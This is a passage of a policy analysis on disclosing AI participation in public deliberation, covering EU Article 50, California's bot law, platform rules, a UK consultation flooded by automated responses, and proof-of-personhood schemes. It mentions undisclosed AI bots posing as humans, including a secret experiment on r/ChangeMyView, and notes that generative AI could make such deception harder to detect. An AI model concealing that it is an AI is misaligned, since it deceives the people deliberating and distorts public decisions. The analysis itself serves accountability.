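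Experiments may be exempt from Article 50. The Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the European Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Research ethics and data protection law still apply. A separate exclusion for testing before a product's release does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so a company couldn't use it to justify testing an unlabelled bot on a public forum.

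### A facilitator, a resident and a group statement

The same rules give quite different answers for the other ways in which AI enters a deliberation:

| Case | Does Article 50 require disclosure? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly's AI facilitator | Yes, and the provider must build it in | Whether a general notice to the group is enough |
| A campaign's bot in an open forum | Yes, and the campaign must usually label the text as well | Who is responsible if the campaign only wrote the instructions |
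| A resident's AI-drafted comment | No, if she writes in a personal capacity | When a comment becomes professional |
| An AI-written group statement | Yes, if published without proper human review | Whether the members' own review counts |

An AI facilitator that writes to members interacts with them directly. An assembly chosen by lot will usually include some people who don't readily recognise an AI, so organisers would be unwise to rely on the exception for obvious cases. A name such as "Facilitator 1" would not be enough by itself to tell members that the facilitator is an AI. But if a human facilitator properly reviews the AI's questions and puts them to the group herself, the rule on direct interaction no longer applies, and members have no right under Article 50 to know that an AI wrote the questions.

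It is less clear whether process-level disclosure meets the rules. Organisers who announce that one of six speakers is an AI have literally told members that they are interacting with one. However, the Commission rejects general notices that are not specific enough to the system's outputs and interactions, such as "Services on this website use AI". An announcement about one group is more specific, but it still doesn't tell a member whether the message in front of her comes from the AI. Naming the AI just before the final vote would be too late on this reading, because the notice is due at the first interaction. The members' consent would not clearly help either, since Article 50 has no exception for people who agree not to know. European organisers who want to try this should get legal advice first.

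The resident who asks a chatbot to draft her comment on the clinic has much more freedom under the Act. She sends the comment herself, so the chatbot doesn't interact with its readers, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from deployers' duties. If she runs the pharmacy next door and writes to protect its trade, she is probably acting professionally. She may then have to label the comment, depending on whether it informs the public and how carefully she reviewed it.

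Her chatbot's provider must also mark generated text in a way that software can detect. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Ordinary readers can't see the mark. Tools that only do standard editing, such as correcting spelling, don't need to add it.

The European Commission expects AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, to disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. This makes it easier to hold somebody responsible. But if systems such as SecondVoice, which speak for a member of the group, count as agents, naming the member would defeat their purpose. As worded, Article 50 requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI, so designers could argue that it is enough to disclose that the AI speaks for someone in the group, without naming that person.

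Members who use a tool that writes group statements, such as the Habermas Machine, are probably interacting with it directly, because it responds to what they write, so they should know that it is an AI. A tool that collects opinions once and gives the organisers a summary is closer to the back-office systems that the Commission leaves out.

The rule on public-interest text applies once the organisers publish the statement. The Commission describes human review as the work of people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and includes fact-checking as a minimum. The five residents' review might not meet that standard, even though they criticised a draft and voted on the revision, and so examined its substance more closely than many editors would. The organisers could have an official check the facts and take editorial responsibility. They could then lawfully publish "We believe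 the clinic should stay open" without mentioning the AI. The council would know who is responsible for the text but not how the group arrived at its wording.

If the organisers use an AI to make substantive changes to the statement's wording after the review, the exception no longer applies and the text needs a label.

### American laws and platform rules

California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act, in force since July 2019, is older and much narrower. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot to deceive a person in California about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. The ban applies only if the operator intends to mislead, and an operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. It covers only bots on public platforms with at least ten million monthly US visitors, and it places no duty on the platforms.

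A campaign's undisclosed bot could therefore break the law if Californians were voting on the clinic in a local referendum. It probably would not if the council were deciding the question after an online discussion, since nobody would be voting in an election. Article 50 doesn't depend on the purpose of the conversation or on proof that anyone meant to deceive. California's law, however, puts responsibility directly on the person who uses the bot, which avoids some of the difficulty over who counts as a provider.

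Disclosure laws in other states mostly protect consumers. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it when the customer clearly asks, and requires people in licensed occupations to disclose it without being asked in some high-risk conversations. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots used in trade that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are human. Neither law was written for group deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly or a discussion among neighbours.

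Platform rules can fill some of these gaps, though they vary even within one site. Reddit lets volunteer moderators add their own rules to the company's, so r/ChangeMyView could ban undisclosed AI while other forums had no rule about it. After the secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in May 2025 that the company would use outside services to check that some users were human, but did not want to know their names.

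Wikipedia requires editing bot operators to get approval and normally to use a separate account that identifies it as a bot. Discord, a chat service, automatically puts a tag beside accounts created with its official bot tools. It forbids programs from secretly operating ordinary users' accounts, but any that do so get no tag. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic video and sound, but this rule does little about AI-written comments. A moderator who wants to know which speakers are AI therefore usually needs a rule for her own forum and a way to enforce it.

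### If only honest operators use labels

People who want to deceive a group will not label their bots. Labels on other bots may make the deception more effective, because readers who are used to labels will assume that anything unlabelled comes from a person.

Suppose that 20 of a forum's 100 accounts are AI. The operators of 15 are honest and start using labels when a rule requires it, while the other five keep pretending to be human:

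| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled accounts | 100 | 85 |
| Chance that an unlabelled account is an AI | 20% | 5.9% |
| Chance that an unlabelled account is a deceptive AI | 5% | 5.9% |

A reader can rightly conclude that an unlabelled account is now more likely to belong to a human. But she would be wrong to become less wary of deception, because the five deceptive accounts remain and make up a slightly larger share of unlabelled accounts. She can't pick them out by reading more closely, because people are poor at recognising AI in conversation.

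This is a good reason not to present the absence of a label as a guarantee that a participant is human. The case for abandoning labels is weaker, because most of the AI in organised deliberation comes from councils, universities and suppliers that have reputations to protect and can be fined. A disclosure rule also makes concealment itself an offence. Without one, a regulator who catches a campaign using a bot may have to prove that what the bot wrote was false or caused harm.

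Honest disclosure can still put people at a disadvantage. In its 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping, the UK government made every respondent state whether they had links to the tobacco industry. According to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), 307 said they had. The government summarised their views but did not consider them when it decided its policy, because an international treaty obliges it to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Anyone who lied about such links and wasn't caught had their views considered like those of any other member of the public. If organisers similarly ignored all labelled AI contributions, operators would have a strong reason to leave the label off, so organisers who want honest labels should promise to consider what a labelled AI says.

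### The vaping consultation

The same consultation shows how much concealed automation can distort a result. It ran from 12 October to 6 December 2023 and received 118,756 responses. The health department judged 90,835 of them, or 76%, to be fraudulent and automated, leaving 27,921 others.

Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the case in the journal Tobacco Control in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and that over 99.9% of these three-question responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. If the flagged responses had been counted, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6% of the remaining respondents supported them.

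Many press reports attributed the responses to AI, including Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, and The Guardian, which also called them AI bots. No published evidence shows that generative AI was involved. The flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, although the form had 27 comment boxes. A simple script can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times. The government referred to "automated programmes", and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) also uses "automated" and "bot" rather than "AI". According to Bot Mutiny, the study doesn't identify the technology or the sender.

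The researchers could not check the department's classification either, because the department refused to release the technical data and has not disclosed its exact methods. It has said only that the fraudulent responses didn't fit the path a person would take through the form, and that many were duplicates sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Those are strong signs of automation, but outsiders can't tell whether the department also removed real people's responses or missed subtler bots.

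Tobacco Reporter's *Spam flavor* (2018) describes an earlier suspected case, in which the US Food and Drug Administration received 255,000 comments criticising flavoured vapes, reportedly from four internet addresses. Some copied the wording of a letter from an anti-smoking group, but that doesn't show that the group sent them, since anyone can copy a public letter. The British study may still be the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a public health consultation, as the University of Bath describes it.

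Article 50 would have done little in the British case, even if it had applied there in 2023. The Act doesn't count a simple script as an AI system, and ticking boxes on a form isn't a conversation with a person. The harm came from the number of responses, which made one or a few senders look like tens of thousands of people. Officials discovered this from patterns in the data, and labels on the responses would have helped mainly by letting them identify which ones to exclude.

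Generative AI could make the next attempt much harder to detect by writing a different comment for each invented respondent and sending the comments slowly from many addresses. Maani told The Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about", so the department's success with crude bots doesn't show how well it would do against careful ones.

### Proving that a participant is a person

If officials can't recognise bots from what they write, they could ask every respondent to prove that they are human. Proof-of-personhood schemes aim to do this without revealing which human. A typical design works like this:

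1. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who has not registered before, for instance by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris.
2. The issuer puts a digital credential on that person's phone.
3. When a forum asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also generates a code that is always the same for that forum but different for every other site. The forum can then refuse a second account from the same person, and two sites can't compare codes to find out who uses both.

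Such a scheme would have stopped a script from sending 90,835 responses unless its operator had that many credentials. The operator could still pay people to lend theirs. At £5 each, 90,835 credentials would cost about £454,000, which is far more than it costs to run a script but perhaps affordable for an industry facing a ban.

A credential also proves only that an account belongs to a person. The resident who pastes in a chatbot's argument and a campaigner who lets an AI run her account all day would both pass. Proof of personhood limits how many accounts an operator can have, so it is much better at protecting a count of opinions than at showing that a human wrote a particular message. It would not prevent organised campaigns by real people either. In an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns.

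How much anonymity people lose depends on the design. The issuer learns who has registered, and people must trust it not to keep more data than it needs or work with websites to trace them. World, a company that scans people's irises with a device called the Orb, has faced this objection in several countries. Theft of iris data is also harder to remedy than theft of a password, because a person can't replace an iris. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data in Spain.

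Even a verification scheme that never reveals names can take away the anonymity people now get from keeping separate accounts. Someone who discusses football under one screen name may open a second account to write about an illness. If the forum allows one account per person, both topics appear under the same name, and her neighbours may work out from the football posts whose illness it is. The forum could let each verified person use several names but cast only one vote. An operator with a few credentials could then fill the discussion with fake participants.

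Some people would also be left out because they have no passport or smartphone, or don't want to register. Bot Mutiny quotes Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos on the vaping case. She warned that every barrier to bots "also makes it harder for real people to take part". In a consultation on a night clinic, those left out might include homeless patients and recent migrants, who may depend on the clinic most.

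How much proof organisers ask for should therefore depend on what they do with the responses. An assembly chosen by lot has little need for a credential, because its organisers invite particular people and usually meet them. Organisers who only want arguments can check whether the argument in an unverified comment is sound. If officials intend to report that 80% of respondents supported a ban, they need better evidence that the respondents exist. They could ask for contact details and verify a random sample. If the department's classification was right, verifying 100 randomly chosen respondents to the vaping consultation would have exposed about 76 as fraudulent, which would have been enough to show that the headline figure was worthless.
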